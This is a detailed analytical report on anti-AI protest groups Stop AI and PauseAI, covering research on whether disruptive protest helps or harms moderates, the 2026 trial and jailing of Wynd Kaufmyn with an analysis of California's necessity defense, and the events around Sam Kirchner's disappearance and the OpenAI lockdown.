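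The awareness figures also call for caution. After the protests, 92% of respondents said they had heard of Just Stop Oil, but about 60% also claimed to know an organisation that Social Change Lab had made up, so some evidently overstated their knowledge. The survey also described both groups to respondents, which may have drawn their attention to a difference they would otherwise have missed.

People who heard more about Just Stop Oil did not become more willing to donate to Friends of the Earth, sign its petitions or attend its events, and they did not become more supportive of climate policies. Their support for these policies may have fallen slightly, but the drop was too small to rule out chance. People who already felt close to Friends of the Earth seemed to become keener on climate policy while sceptics became less keen, but this pattern was also weak in the changes over the fortnight.

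An earlier campaign, Just Stop Oil's blockade of oil depots in April 2022, seems to have gone better. Social Change Lab commissioned three polls of about 2,000 people each around the time of the protests, and found no loss of support for climate policy and more willingness to take part in activism. It suspects the public thought it fairer to disrupt the oil industry than to trap drivers on a motorway. That explanation would favour Stop AI, whose blockades were mostly at OpenAI's doors, but the two campaigns also differed in size and prior news coverage.

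### Support for the cause

A protest could make moderates more popular and still turn people against the moderates' goals. In *The activist's dilemma*, Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020) tested how extreme tactics affect public support, using six experiments on movements that included animal rights, opposition to abortion and opposition to Donald Trump. In all six, participants supported a movement less when its members used more extreme tactics, such as blocking a highway or vandalising property. In five, they also supported its central cause less. The effect was largely independent of participants' earlier views.

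Two of the three researchers on the earlier study also worked on the 2022 experiments. The findings are compatible because the earlier study measured opinions of the disruptive movement and its cause, while the 2022 experiments measured opinions of a different, peaceful group. Simpson and colleagues also checked for damage to broader support for animal rights and climate policy, and found none.

One of the 2020 experiments closely resembles Stop AI's case. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that conservatives, who generally opposed abortion, supported the anti-abortion movement less after reading that activists had blocked the entrance to an abortion clinic. Their support fell even though the target was directly connected to the activists' cause. In a pilot study, the researchers also questioned 121 activists, nearly all of whom were at least somewhat willing to use extreme tactics.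 These activists expected such tactics to win public support.

The French experiment's results match those of the 2020 study. Extreme protests reduced support for the activists, willingness to join the climate movement and support for policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies. The losses were larger when the tactics were more extreme. The occupation of an office building is the protest in the experiment most similar to a sit-in at OpenAI. It was presumably one of the milder extreme actions and so did less harm than sabotage, but the overall results give no reason to think it helped.

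Other researchers have found little or no harm to the cause. Joly, Wagner and Carstens (2025), in *Worth the Risk?*, found that people disliked mass obstruction by climate activists but supported their demands as much as before. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two experiments by Nylund and colleagues, with 178 Australian students and 511 British adults. Reading about activists who had blockaded and spray-painted property lowered participants' opinion of the activists but raised their own concern and intention to act. Dana Fisher, Oscar Berglund and Colin Davis reached a similar conclusion about climate concern in a 2023 *Nature* article, which CECE's *How Effective are Climate Protests at Swaying Policy* (2023) summarises.

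People are also poor judges of how protests affect them. In the University of Pennsylvania's *Public Disapproval of Disruptive Climate Change Protests*, 46% of respondents said disruptive tactics lowered their support for action on climate change, and 13% said the tactics raised it. But when the researchers reminded some people of such protests in an experiment, their beliefs about climate change didn't change. Many of the 46% may only have been expressing annoyance.

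Some of the damage may also be brief. After animal rights activists disrupted the Grand National, a British horse race, attitudes towards animals worsened, but they had improved again six months later, according to the Commons Library's *Disruptive protest tactics*. An experiment that measures opinion a few minutes after someone reads an article would record only the first reaction.

There is strong evidence that disruption makes the disruptive group less popular, but the evidence on whether it reduces support for the group's cause is mixed. PauseAI goes too far when it says in its guide for organisers that there is no evidence that protests backfire unless they are violent. Two substantial studies found that nonviolent tactics such as blocking a highway or occupying an office can reduce support for a cause. PauseAI could therefore make a stronger case for obeying the law than it does in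 its guide.

### Attention and policy

*Feinberg et al., 2020*, a page of research notes, reproduces James Ozden's objection to the 2020 study. Ozden, who worked on the Just Stop Oil survey, argues that everyone in an experiment reads about a protest, whether it is a quiet march or a roadblock, but in real life most people never hear about the march. A roadblock might persuade a smaller share of the people who hear about it and still do more good overall, because many more people hear about it.

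A roadblock's wider reach helps only if the roadblock has some positive effect on the people it reaches. Suppose a march raises the support of a million people by two points each, while a roadblock raises the support of ten million people by one point each. The roadblock gains five times as much support in total. If it lowers support by a point instead, the larger audience makes the loss worse. A comparison between mild and extreme protests can't distinguish these cases, but the French experiment, which had a control group, found a loss. Attention is more clearly useful when the public already agrees with the activists but politicians are ignoring the issue.

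The usual example is Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads to demand that the government insulate homes. Most of the public disliked them for it, and the group later declared that its direct action had failed. But Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab told Transformer that more moderate groups working on insulation then gained traction, and that this led to real changes in policy. Social Change Lab credits the roadblocks with greatly raising the issue's profile.

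The Insulate Britain case shows how unpopular activists might help a policy get adopted, but it is weak evidence that they did. Energy prices in Britain soared soon after the protests and would have made politicians more interested in insulation anyway. Insulation is also a fairly modest demand, and established groups had practical proposals ready for ministers to adopt. A worldwide halt to AI development would require far more of a government. An AI campaign might more easily repeat Insulate Britain's success with a narrower request, such as safety tests before release, but neither PauseAI nor Stop AI considers that enough.

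A climate activist from Singapore gave another example in a comment on Social Change Lab's report. Even a person protesting alone needs a police permit in Singapore, so a protest that would be ordinary in London counts as radical there. The activist broke with the moderates' methods in 2020. A public controversy and a year of organising followed, and then the government announced a firm net-zero date and raised its planned carbon tax from $5 to $80. The activist had guessed beforehand that the protest had a 1% chance of making a difference, and the sequence of events doesn't show that it did.

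Broader research on policy is no more decisive. Dasch and colleagues list two studies that found radical flanks helped campaigns make progress and one that found no significant effect. *Do protests work?*, a critical review of the evidence, gives 90% odds that protests work in at least some contexts, but reports uncertainty about how far that result applies elsewhere. It supports Social Change Lab's main conclusions but argues that the group overstates the strength of some of its evidence.

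### What researchers have tested about AI

Nobody appears to have published an experiment on how people react to a blockade of an AI company, or a poll on whether Stop AI's arrests changed opinions of PauseAI. Research on AI campaigning has mostly tested messages.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), 1,063 people judged different ways of talking about AI risk. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and messages about extinction did worst in every demographic group. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* discusses a Social Change Lab trial from March 2026 that measured how willing 3,467 British adults were to act on different harms from AI. As its title suggests, it casts doubt on whether campaigners should open with extinction. Social Change Lab research seen by Transformer around the same time found that autonomous weapons were the issue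 most likely to make people view AI as a threat.

These studies bear on blockades indirectly. Willer advises activists who use extreme tactics to explain them, for example with signs that show why the cause is urgent, so that onlookers don't attribute the disruption to bad character. Stop AI explained its blockades mostly by talking about extinction, which seems to move people least. Its more recent emphasis on surveillance, jobs and weapons might work better in protests outside an AI company, though this too is untested.

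### Would the effect apply to Stop AI?

Stop AI's arrests can make PauseAI look better by contrast only to people who know that they are two separate groups. Social Change Lab warns that its result may hold best in large movements, where the moderates and the radicals are easy to tell apart, and Leicht doubts that AI safety meets this condition. Friends of the Earth was well known before Just Stop Oil existed, but PauseAI and Stop AI were both young and little known. Their names mean nearly the same thing, and even critics on the Effective Altruism Forum confused them.

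PauseAI can improve its chances by publicly disowning Stop AI's methods, as it has done, though this helps only with people who hear the disavowal. The Austrian experiment suggests that such distancing matters, and Simpson and colleagues also expect moderates to be more likely to benefit if they successfully dissociate themselves from radicals.

PauseAI also fits the role of the moderate group imperfectly. Its methods are moderate by the standards of these experiments, in which the peaceful groups marched, lobbied and collected signatures. But those groups had modest goals, such as better public understanding of climate change, while PauseAI wants to stop an industry's main line of research. A think tank that asks for safety tests is a closer match. If Stop AI's blockades helped other groups by making them look moderate in comparison, incrementalists who disapproved of the blockades may have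 gained more than PauseAI did.

Stop AI was probably too small for the general public to react to it either way. *Where is the AI safety movement?* (2025), written by a member of Social Change Lab for Waging Nonviolence, discussed public resistance to AI, including Hollywood strikes, walkouts at Google and opposition to facial recognition. It appeared four months after Stop AI's fourth blockade of OpenAI but mentioned neither Stop AI nor PauseAI, and said that no movement was holding AI to account. *AI is on the march. Is the AI safety movement ready?* (Rogers, Ostarek and Nadel, 2025) likewise described civil society's response as small, concentrated in the richer countries of the Global North, and divided between people worried about present harms and people worried about extinction.

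The effect of a protest on average opinion is roughly the share of people who notice it multiplied by its effect on each of them. If one adult in twenty had heard of the blockades and reacted as Simpson's participants did, support for moderate groups would have risen by 0.007 of a standard deviation, far too little for an ordinary poll to detect. Any harm would have been reduced in the same proportion. The events of 2024 and early 2025 probably affected public opinion less than Stop AI hoped or its critics feared, although a bigger campaign could help or harm moderates more.

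Stop AI chose a more favourable target. It blocked the offices of a company that is building what it wants banned, so onlookers can see the connection at once. Laura Thomas-Walters, an Extinction Rebellion activist who co-wrote a review of climate protest research, told Grist that disruption should target institutions such as banks and corporations. The better results from the oil depots support this, but the abortion clinic experiment shows that a relevant target is not enough to keep people's sympathy. Commons Library's *Making a scene and making sense* concludes that even disruptive protests without an obvious link to their demand are not purely harmful to a movement.

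Public opinion before the protest also matters. A commenter on Social Change Lab's report argued that radical tactics are good at forcing action on a popular cause but may backfire on an unpopular one. Social Change Lab replied that most people have no firm view on unfamiliar issues, and that disruption makes them form one. Polls show majorities against superintelligence, but many respondents have probably thought little about it, so AI is both a popular cause and an unfamiliar issue. A blockade could be the first thing they learn about the subject, which would give it more influence, good or bad, than another climate protest has.

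### What each side can fairly claim

Stop AI can cite these studies to argue that peaceful disruption doesn't always hurt a movement's moderates and sometimes helps them a little, but the studies don't support its hope of bringing 12 million Americans into peaceful protest. In nearly every experiment, the radical group itself became less popular, and in the French one, extreme tactics also made people less willing to join the movement. Blockades may still attract the few committed recruits whom Roger Hallam values, since none of these studies was designed to detect them.

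The research supports PauseAI's decision to stay lawful if it wants public approval, and its decision to publicly stress that it is separate from Stop AI. It gives less support to the fear that another group's peaceful blockade will ruin PauseAI's reputation than to the fear that another group's violence will.

Incrementalists can't cite a general finding that radicals discredit moderates, because experiments have more often found a small benefit or no effect. But they can reply that researchers questioned students and ordinary adults, while they worry more about legislators, officials and staff at AI companies, who are far more likely than the public to have heard of Stop AI. A member of Parliament who thinks a blockade reflects badly on everyone in AI safety can refuse a meeting, whatever the average voter thinks. Nobody has measured how often that happens.

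## The San Francisco prosecution and the necessity defense

In June 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Wynd Kaufmyn for her part in a Stop AI blockade that chained OpenAI's doors on 22 February 2025. She went to jail in August. Her lawyer had planned to use the necessity defense, the argument that a defendant had to break the law to prevent a greater harm. To succeed, Kaufmyn would have had to prove much of what PauseAI and Stop AI disagree about, including that the danger was too close for lawful protest to deal with.

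### The postponed trials of 2025

Stop AI told supporters in a notice that Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter would face a jury on 6 January 2025 for the three blockades of the previous autumn, though the court would probably postpone the trial until late January. The two planned to plead necessity because, the group wrote, OpenAI "is building something that could kill everyone". Nobody from Stop AI stood trial in San Francisco in 2025.

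Kirchner and Reichstadter already faced charges when they returned to blockade OpenAI in February, and Kaufmyn became a defendant as a result of that blockade. KQED reported that all three readily admitted obstructing the company's business and wanted a trial to publicise their cause. By the autumn, the court had set a new date of Friday 5 December.

The defendants wanted Sam Altman as a witness. In November 2025, a member of the defense team walked up to him on stage at a San Francisco theatre, where he was appearing with the basketball coach Steve Kerr, and served him with a subpoena, a legal order to testify. The incident made national news. Reichstadter told KQED that Altman would have to testify that he was "consciously endangering the existence of humanity". Altman's evidence would have had a narrower use in court. His past warnings about AI had no bearing on whether Kaufmyn had sat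 in front of the doors, but they could help show that a reasonable person might fear AI, which is one of the things a defendant who pleads necessity has to prove.

Altman's lawyers asked the court to throw out the subpoena. At a hearing on 21 November, Judge Maria Evangelista left that decision to whichever judge would preside over the trial. Stop AI had invited reporters to the courthouse steps that morning to meet the three defendants, their lawyers and AI experts. The invitation, which Techdirt later found, quoted Kirchner as saying that the defendants were acting on a "legal and moral obligation". Kirchner did not come to the hearing, so Evangelista issued a bench warrant for his arrest. OpenAI locked down its offices the same day because of threats that the authorities believed he had made.

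After an earlier arrest, a judge had ordered Reichstadter to stay away from OpenAI's premises. On 3 December he announced on X that he would go on protesting there, and the next day police arrested him outside the headquarters for allegedly violating the order. He was still in the county jail without bond on the Friday his trial had been due to begin, but the court had already moved the trial to 29 January 2026. Gazetteer SF later reported that the court quashed Altman's subpoena that December.

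### Kaufmyn's trial

There was no verdict in January, and when a trial went ahead in 2026, Kaufmyn was the only defendant. She had learned the date of her court appearance only the Thursday before, and Gazetteer SF was the only news outlet at her press conference that morning. Her lawyer, Rose Mishaan, planned to argue necessity, but the judge had not yet decided whether to allow it. Kaufmyn expected the trial to take about ten days if he allowed it and less if he didn't. She also hoped to subpoena Altman again, but no report of the trial mentions him as a witness.

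The San Francisco District Attorney had charged Kaufmyn with four misdemeanors under the California Penal Code:

- interfering with a business (section 602.1(a))
- trespassing with intent to interfere with a business (section 602(k))
- unlawful assembly (section 407)
- refusing to disperse at a riot (section 409)

The last charge can cover a handful of people sitting on the ground because section 409 also applies to anyone who stays at an unlawful assembly after a warning to leave.

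Stuart Russell, the Berkeley AI researcher, testified as an expert witness for the defense. Accounts of the trial do not include what he told the jury, so it is unclear whether he discussed human extinction. NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026) reports that a federal judge in Oakland barred him from discussing extinction or catastrophe in Elon Musk's civil suit against OpenAI, for which he was also preparing that spring. That decision did not bind a state judge in San Francisco, where the defendant had acted out of fear of extinction.

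The jury found Kaufmyn guilty on all four counts. The San Francisco District Attorney announced the convictions on 9 June, and Local News Matters' *Jury finds woman guilty in protest that blocked access to OpenAI headquarters* (2026) listed the same four counts the next day. Mishaan then told Gazetteer SF that Judge Michael Begert had dismissed the first count, interfering with a business, "because of first amendment issues". The First Amendment protects free speech and peaceful assembly.

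Mishaan's statement is the only source for that dismissal, and in August, Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It’s an Adversary Threatening Humanity* still listed interfering with a business among the offences for which Kaufmyn was in jail. Mishaan was in court and had little reason to misstate a ruling that anyone could check, so the journalists probably relied on the prosecutor's June announcement. If she was right, three convictions remain, including one for trespassing with intent to interfere with a business, which covers much the same conduct as the dismissed count.

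### The sentence

Kaufmyn faced up to a year in jail and had guessed she would get about 30 days. Begert sentenced her to 14 days. Each day served counted as two, so she had to serve seven, starting on Friday 14 August. She also owed fines and fees, which she could work off with 128 hours of community service.

Begert also ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. On the day of the blockade, police had offered to let the protesters continue on the public sidewalk a few feet from the doors. The stay-away order presumably covers that stretch, so it would bar Kaufmyn from standing there even to protest lawfully. Mishaan planned to challenge the order at the next court date. Neither the outcome of that challenge nor any appeal against the convictions has been reported.

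IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026) described Kaufmyn, by then 69, as probably the first person jailed for an anti-AI protest, and Democracy Now! used similar words. This is true only of people serving a sentence, because Reichstadter had been in the same county's jail in December 2025 over a protest at the same company, though no court had convicted him over it.

### California's test for necessity

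Judges developed the necessity defense for emergencies, and California's legislature never wrote it into law. The usual examples are a starving person who steals food and a prisoner who escapes to avoid an imminent sexual assault. A defendant who pleads necessity can admit the crime and ask the jury to acquit because the harm avoided was worse, so Kaufmyn could plead it without denying what she had done.

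The Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 3403. Necessity* (2025) is the standard instruction that judges read to juries. Under it, a defendant must prove six things:

1. She acted in an emergency to prevent significant bodily harm or evil to herself or someone else.
2. She had no adequate legal alternative.
3. Her acts did not create a greater danger than the one avoided.
4. She actually believed that the act was necessary to prevent the harm.
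5. A reasonable person in the same circumstances would have believed it too.
6. She did not substantially contribute to the emergency.

Prosecutors have to prove a crime beyond a reasonable doubt. A defendant who claims necessity has a lighter burden, since she only has to show that each of the six elements is more likely true than not. But before the jury can consider the defense, she must offer substantial evidence for every element. If she can't, the judge may refuse to instruct the jury on necessity, and the jury then has no legal basis for acquitting her on that ground.

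*People v. Hsiung* (2026), reproduced on animallaw.info, is California's most recent appeal ruling on activists and necessity, and came out less than six weeks before the verdict on Kaufmyn. Wayne Hsiung co-founded Direct Action Everywhere, an animal rights network whose members enter farms without permission, film the conditions and carry out animals they think need a vet. In 2018 he led several hundred people onto an egg farm in Sonoma County, north of San Francisco, and in 2019 he advised activists who entered a duck farm nearby. The trial judge did not let him argue necessity. In 2023 a jury convicted him of conspiracy and two counts of trespass, and he served about half of a 90-day sentence.

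On 30 April 2026 the Court of Appeal for the First District, which includes San Francisco, agreed that the necessity defense was not available to Hsiung, but it reversed two of his three convictions because of a separate defense, mistake of law. Both parts of the ruling are relevant to Stop AI.

### Applying the test to the blockade

Kaufmyn would have had the least trouble with the third and sixth requirements. She doesn't build AI, so she had not contributed to the danger. Chaining the doors of a closed office also poses a trivial danger compared with human extinction. A prosecutor could reply that the chained doors might trap someone inside during a fire, but there is no report that anyone was in danger that Saturday.

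The emergency is much harder to establish. California courts require the threatened harm to be in the "immediate future", but in November 2025 Kaufmyn spoke of a credible risk of extinction within one to three years. The court in Hsiung's case also defined an emergency as an unforeseen situation that calls for immediate action, and treated planning as evidence against one. Hsiung's group had trained volunteers, hired a vet, consulted lawyers and timed both protests to coincide with an activist conference. Stop AI planned less elaborately, but it announced both the February protest and the likely arrests in advance.

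A serious objection to such a strict test is that if superintelligence would kill everyone and nobody could switch it off, the last chance to prevent the disaster might come well before the disaster itself. A court that insisted on immediate harm would then recognise the emergency only when it was too late to act. Reichstadter made this point, writing that "we do not know which day will be the last" on which people can still stop the race. Animal rights lawyers have a related complaint. *Can you trespass to save a chicken?* (Roemer, 2026) quotes one of them, Christopher Berry, who argues that ongoing cruelty is still an emergency.

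An older California case gives Berry some support. A homeless man who had slept in a public park despite a local ban won on appeal the right to argue necessity. His situation was neither sudden nor unforeseen, since he needed somewhere to sleep every night, but the harm he faced would have come that same night, and sleeping in the park prevented it. Stop AI would have to show that the last chance to prevent the harm it fears was near and that blocking a door would make use of that chance. An argument that any day could be the last chance would justify a blockade every day, and judges have kept the defense narrow to avoid such results.

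Stop AI's case was probably weakest on the requirement that there be no legal alternative. Kaufmyn could vote, lobby, join PauseAI or move a few feet and keep protesting. Even if none of these would have stopped OpenAI, the chain would not have stopped it either, so a sidewalk protest was at least as good an option as the blockade.

The closest precedent is *In re Weller*, a 1985 California case about people who trespassed at a factory that made nuclear missiles. They too feared mass death from a lawful industry, and they lost because they had not shown that they lacked an adequate alternative to trespassing. Hsiung had tried the alternatives more than most protesters, contacting the authorities dozens of times. The judges still doubted that he had run out of legal options, because he had not filed the sworn complaint about animal cruelty that state law provides for. Stop AI had no such procedure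 to use, since no law forbade building AGI. The lack of a law might seem to support its claim that it had no legal alternative, but it also made the defense harder, because California courts refuse to let necessity override lawmakers' policy choices. Hsiung lost even though animal cruelty is a crime in California, so an activist who wants to stop something legal starts from a weaker position.

There is little doubt that Kaufmyn is sincere, but the fourth requirement concerns the act as well as the danger. She had to believe that sitting in front of the doors was necessary to prevent extinction, which is hard to reconcile with choosing a closed office and treating the arrests as publicity. Someone can sincerely believe that arrests will eventually lead to a ban while knowing that a given blockade will prevent nothing by itself.

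Russell could help most with the fifth requirement. Because he is a leading researcher who takes the risk seriously, his testimony would be good evidence that a reasonable person could fear AI. His authority doesn't extend to whether a reasonable person would expect chaining a door to avert the danger. Altman's testimony would have had the same limit.

The long delay can't have helped the defense either. A jury should judge Kaufmyn's beliefs as they were on the day of the blockade, but these jurors were considering an alleged emergency more than fifteen months later, when OpenAI was still operating.

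The court in Hsiung's case ended its discussion of necessity with a passage from *Weller*, in which Justice Clinton White wrote that historians may come to see some illegal protests as justified, but that those who defy the law "must be prepared to bear the short-term consequences of their actions". Civil disobedience normally includes accepting punishment, but a defendant who pleads necessity is asking to avoid it. Kaufmyn contested the charges but told Gazetteer SF that she was willing to accept the consequences.

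### An honest mistake about the law

The other half of the Hsiung ruling gives activists a narrower defense. An honest mistake about the law can be a defense to a specific intent crime, which requires a further purpose beyond meaning to do the act, if the mistake shows that the person lacked that purpose. Trespassing under section 602(k) is a specific intent crime because the trespasser must intend to injure property or interfere with a lawful business.

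Hsiung had gone to the egg farm with a written opinion from Hadar Aviram, a law professor, that rescuers should be able to argue necessity successfully. Bonnie Klapper, a former federal prosecutor, had given him similar advice about the duck farm. The Court of Appeal held that both were wrong about necessity, but that the jury should have heard that Hsiung believed them. Jurors who accepted that his belief was honest could have found that he lacked the criminal intent required for conspiracy and for trespass under section 602(k), so the court reversed those two convictions. It upheld the third, for refusing to leave private property, because a mistake about the law is no defense to that offense.

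State lawyers had argued that the two defenses contradict each other, since a person can't believe both that an act is lawful and that it was necessary to break the law. The judges disagreed, reasoning that Hsiung could know trespassing is normally a crime and still believe the law excused it in his situation.

Kaufmyn was convicted under section 602(k), the same offence as one of the two convictions overturned in Hsiung. Some evidence suggests that Stop AI's members thought the law was on their side. They had planned a necessity defense before the February blockade, and Reichstadter claimed a "right of necessity" moments before he locked the doors. But Kirchner invited the crowd to join an "act of civil disobedience", which suggests that he knew it was illegal. The jury would also have needed evidence of Kaufmyn's own beliefs, and no report mentions a lawyer advising her that the blockade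 was legal.

It is not known whether she asked Begert for a mistake-of-law instruction. If she did, and had evidence to support it, a refusal would have given her a good ground for appeal on that count. A successful appeal might not have cleared her of every charge, because refusing to disperse resembles refusing to leave, the offence on which Hsiung lost.

Future activists may find the ruling hard to rely on because it rejected necessity for a planned farm rescue, which no California appeal court had done when Klapper and Aviram gave their advice. A lawyer who gave the same advice today would have to explain away Hsiung's case, and a client who had read about it would find it harder to claim an honest mistake. Simpson, in *California Court of Appeal Rejects “Necessity Defense” in Animal Rights Trespass Case*, adds that an opinion written by a sympathetic lawyer to reach a desired result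 would probably count against a claim of good faith. Simpson was writing for farm owners, but the point would apply equally to a letter commissioned before a sit-in at an AI company.

California's attorney general nevertheless thought the ruling went too far, and his office asked the state Supreme Court to depublish it so that lawyers could not cite it as precedent. The office complained that "a belief in necessity is now a defense". That overstates the ruling, because the defendant must honestly believe that the law allows the act, and moral conviction is not enough. The worry is still reasonable, because jurors may struggle to tell a defendant who thought the law excused her from one who thought she was right to break it.

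Both sides asked the Supreme Court to review the case. In late August, the Animal Activist Legal Defense Project's *State Dismisses Charges Against Animal Rights Activist After Appellate Court Reversal* (2026) announced that the state had dropped the reversed charges. Hsiung will therefore not be retried on them, so no jury will decide whether his mistake was honest.

### Did the jury consider necessity?

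No public account of the trial, including the prosecutor's announcement and local reports of the verdict and sentence, establishes whether Begert instructed the jury on necessity. The question was open when Kaufmyn first went to court.

Russell's appearance is the best indication that the jury heard at least part of the necessity argument. Kaufmyn was surprised by the guilty verdict "given the testimony we had" from him, which implies that the jurors were present for it. As an expert on AI, he had nothing to add about whether she sat in front of a door, so his testimony was probably about necessity. The judge in Hsiung's trial ruled out the necessity defense from the start and excluded the evidence about it. A judge who had done the same here would have had little reason to let Russell testify.

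Begert could still have allowed the testimony and withheld the instruction. Judges sometimes hear the evidence before deciding whether it is strong enough to go to the jury. He might also have admitted the testimony as relevant to Kaufmyn's intent, an argument that had become easier to make after the Hsiung ruling.

One later article points more directly to a necessity defense. According to ynet's *הראשונה בעולם* (2026), a Hebrew article whose title means "the first in the world", the jury was not convinced that Kaufmyn's fear justified breaking the law. But the Israeli site published it two months after the verdict, relied on American and British reports, and may have inferred the jury's reasoning from the result. Jurors probably heard why Kaufmyn thought the blockade was necessary, but there is no good evidence that they could legally have acquitted her for that reason.

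Without the necessity instruction, the jury would have had to decide little more than whether Kaufmyn had done what she admitted doing, and a conviction would have been close to certain. Because the jury received the instruction, its guilty verdict means the jurors found that she had failed to prove at least one of the defense's six requirements. They could have agreed with all of Russell's testimony and still convicted her because she had refused to move to the sidewalk.

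The jury did not decide in either case whether AI threatens humanity, although Stop AI had promised a trial that would put that question to ordinary people. The verdict is better evidence of whether sympathy protects defendants like Kaufmyn. Juries sometimes acquit people who are plainly guilty because they dislike the law or admire the cause, and Kaufmyn was about as sympathetic as such a defendant can be, an unarmed retired teacher with a famous expert on her side. The jury still convicted her on every count, in a city where anger at AI was growing. That is a setback for anyone who expects juries to protect blockaders, though it is only one jury's verdict and sets no precedent.

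### The prosecutor and the supporters

District Attorney Brooke Jenkins drew a much broader lesson from the verdict, saying it rejected "the notion that protesters can endanger public safety as a means to an end". She also praised the police for trying to accommodate the protest. Her claim about public safety is hard to support, because endangering people was not among the charges and her office's summary of the evidence describes people sitting in front of a locked door.

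The police offer to let the protesters use the sidewalk is a better argument for the prosecution, because it shows that officers objected to the obstruction and not to the message. Assistant District Attorney Michael Foley, who tried the case, made a more modest claim than the district attorney when he thanked the jurors for focusing on the facts and the governing law.

Kaufmyn said the verdict made her "disappointed in humans". Before she went to jail, she argued that she was the wrong person to lock up, since the heads of AI companies know the dangers and carry on. From jail she told Democracy Now! that AI systems might eventually kill everyone, and that the technology was already contributing to surveillance, job losses, suicides and the killing of Palestinians in Gaza. Several of these harms are happening now, so they are easier to prove than future extinction. But a continuing harm does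 not count as an emergency under the necessity defense, and blocking one office would not have ended any of these harms.

The Human Rights Research Center condemned the imprisonment and called on authorities not to punish peaceful activists disproportionately (Khan, 2026, *AI Safety Protester Jailed as Political Pressure and Public Backlash Over AI*). Begert's dismissal of one count suggests that he saw a free speech problem in at least part of the prosecution. But the First Amendment does not give people a general right to stay on private property, and the Court of Appeal rejected Hsiung's claim that the law against refusing to leave restricts speech.

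It is less clear whether seven days in jail was disproportionate. The sentence was far below the maximum, less than Kaufmyn had expected and much less than the roughly six weeks that Hsiung served. But she was 69, had hurt nobody and, because it was a Saturday, had kept few if any people from their work. The stay-away order is harder to defend than the jail term if it bars her from lawful protest on a public sidewalk.

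The result also makes future prosecutions more likely. In the debate over Stop AI's first blockades, Jason, the former law clerk, suggested that a prosecutor who lost a case like this might not bring another. Jenkins won even though a jury might have been expected to like the defendant, and so has less reason to hesitate over bringing another case.

### The other defendants

Kirchner's case cannot easily go forward while he is missing. He had a warrant against him from the November 2025 hearing, and when Kaufmyn's case came to court in 2026, nobody in Stop AI had seen him since his disappearance. Kaufmyn used the livestream of her press conference to ask him to get in touch. Police apparently also arrested Derek Allen at the February blockade, but he was not among the three defendants that Stop AI and KQED named, and it is unclear what became of his citation.

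Reichstadter was free again by that morning and stood with Kaufmyn on the steps of City Hall. News coverage doesn't record a trial, plea or dismissal for him over the 2024 and 2025 blockades or the alleged breach of the stay-away order. Kaufmyn is the only one of the three with a reported conviction, although Reichstadter fastened the chain that led to her jailing. In November 2026, three months after Kaufmyn served her sentence, police handcuffed Reichstadter again for blocking the lobby entrance at Anthropic.

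## Threats, an attack and PauseAI's efforts to keep its distance

Sam Kirchner disappeared in November 2025 after a quarrel inside Stop AI. The group's leader said the quarrel ended with Kirchner punching him. Five months later, prosecutors say, a man from Texas threw a firebomb at Sam Altman's home. Critics saw both events as signs that the campaign to halt AI was turning people violent. PauseAI had to explain itself each time, although it had never blocked entrances in protest.

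### Kirchner's last week in Stop AI

Stop AI's members elected Matthew Hall as leader on 28 October 2025. Hall and some others wanted a more hopeful message than Kirchner did, and Hall thinks the change left Kirchner feeling "betrayed and scared". On 16 November the group met to plan a demonstration, and Kirchner argued with the others about its wording. Hall and Wynd Kaufmyn say he became so upset that the meeting fell apart, and that he left saying he would go ahead with his idea alone.

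That evening, Hall says, Kirchner demanded access to the group's money. Hall refused because he was worried about what Kirchner might buy, and he says Kirchner then punched him several times in the head. Kaufmyn wasn't there, but she went with Hall to the hospital, where staff checked him for concussion. Hall later showed a journalist his discharge form, which supports his account of the injury but can't prove who caused it. Kirchner has not given his side in public, and no court has ruled on the allegation.

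Hall says Kirchner apologised on Monday morning but seemed torn. Kirchner was exasperated by the movement's slow progress, and Hall remembers him saying that "the nonviolence ship has sailed for me". Hall is the alleged victim, but Stop AI's public statement that week also said Kirchner had renounced nonviolence. Friends had often heard him commit to nonviolence and had believed him. They also described him as hot-headed, and under great strain because he was convinced that AI would soon kill everyone, including his sister.

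Hall and Kaufmyn say members then called the San Francisco police and that nothing came of it. Stop AI expelled Kirchner, kept him from accessing its funds and handled the matter privately for the next few days. According to its statement, which a reader posted on the Effective Altruism Forum with WIRED's report, he accepted responsibility and agreed to publicly acknowledge what he had done. Members were in touch with him until Thursday evening and did not think he was an immediate threat.

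Just before 4 a.m. on Friday, Kirchner posted on X that he was no longer part of Stop AI. He then missed his court hearing, which led to the bench warrant. Members went to his home in West Oakland and found it unlocked and empty. He had taken his bicycle but left his laptop and phone. The group called the police again and warned security teams at the big AI companies. David Krueger, the AI researcher who later spoke at Stop AI's press conference, made similar calls.

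### The lockdown at OpenAI

Shortly before eleven that morning, a 911 caller told police that a man was threatening to hurt people near OpenAI's offices in Mission Bay. OpenAI told its staff there to stay inside. A message on its internal Slack said a man from Stop AI had "expressed interest in causing physical harm to OpenAI employees", and the company circulated three pictures of him. A senior member of its security team later wrote that there was no sign of an active threat, but the company still advised employees to take off their badges when they left and not to wear its logo.

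WIRED did not name the man, but Stop AI named Kirchner the next day. Futurism's *OpenAI Locks Down Office After Violent Threat* reported that it was still unclear whether Kirchner had made the threats.

Accounts also differ on what Kirchner had threatened. Callers told police that he planned to go to several OpenAI offices to "murder people", according to a San Francisco Standard report quoted in Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric* (2025). Stop AI said it knew of no specific threat. At least some of the callers seem to have been his fellow activists, so either they told police more than the group told the public or the threat became more definite as people repeated it.

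The reports of a weapon may have grown in the same way. Stop AI's statement said Hall feared Kirchner "might procure a weapon". On police radio, this became an allegation that he might already have bought weapons. In early December, police were still looking for him and warned that he could be armed and dangerous. Kaufmyn and another friend suspected he had gone camping. No attack on OpenAI followed, and Kirchner was still missing in July 2026.

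Stop AI expelled Kirchner, one of its founders, and reported him to the police and to the companies it was campaigning against, which is evidence against the claim that it tolerated violence. Its handling of him is still open to criticism, because it didn't warn the companies until the fifth day after the alleged assault, when nobody knew where he was. An adviser to Stop AI later wrote of feeling responsible for not noticing that Kirchner might go so far.

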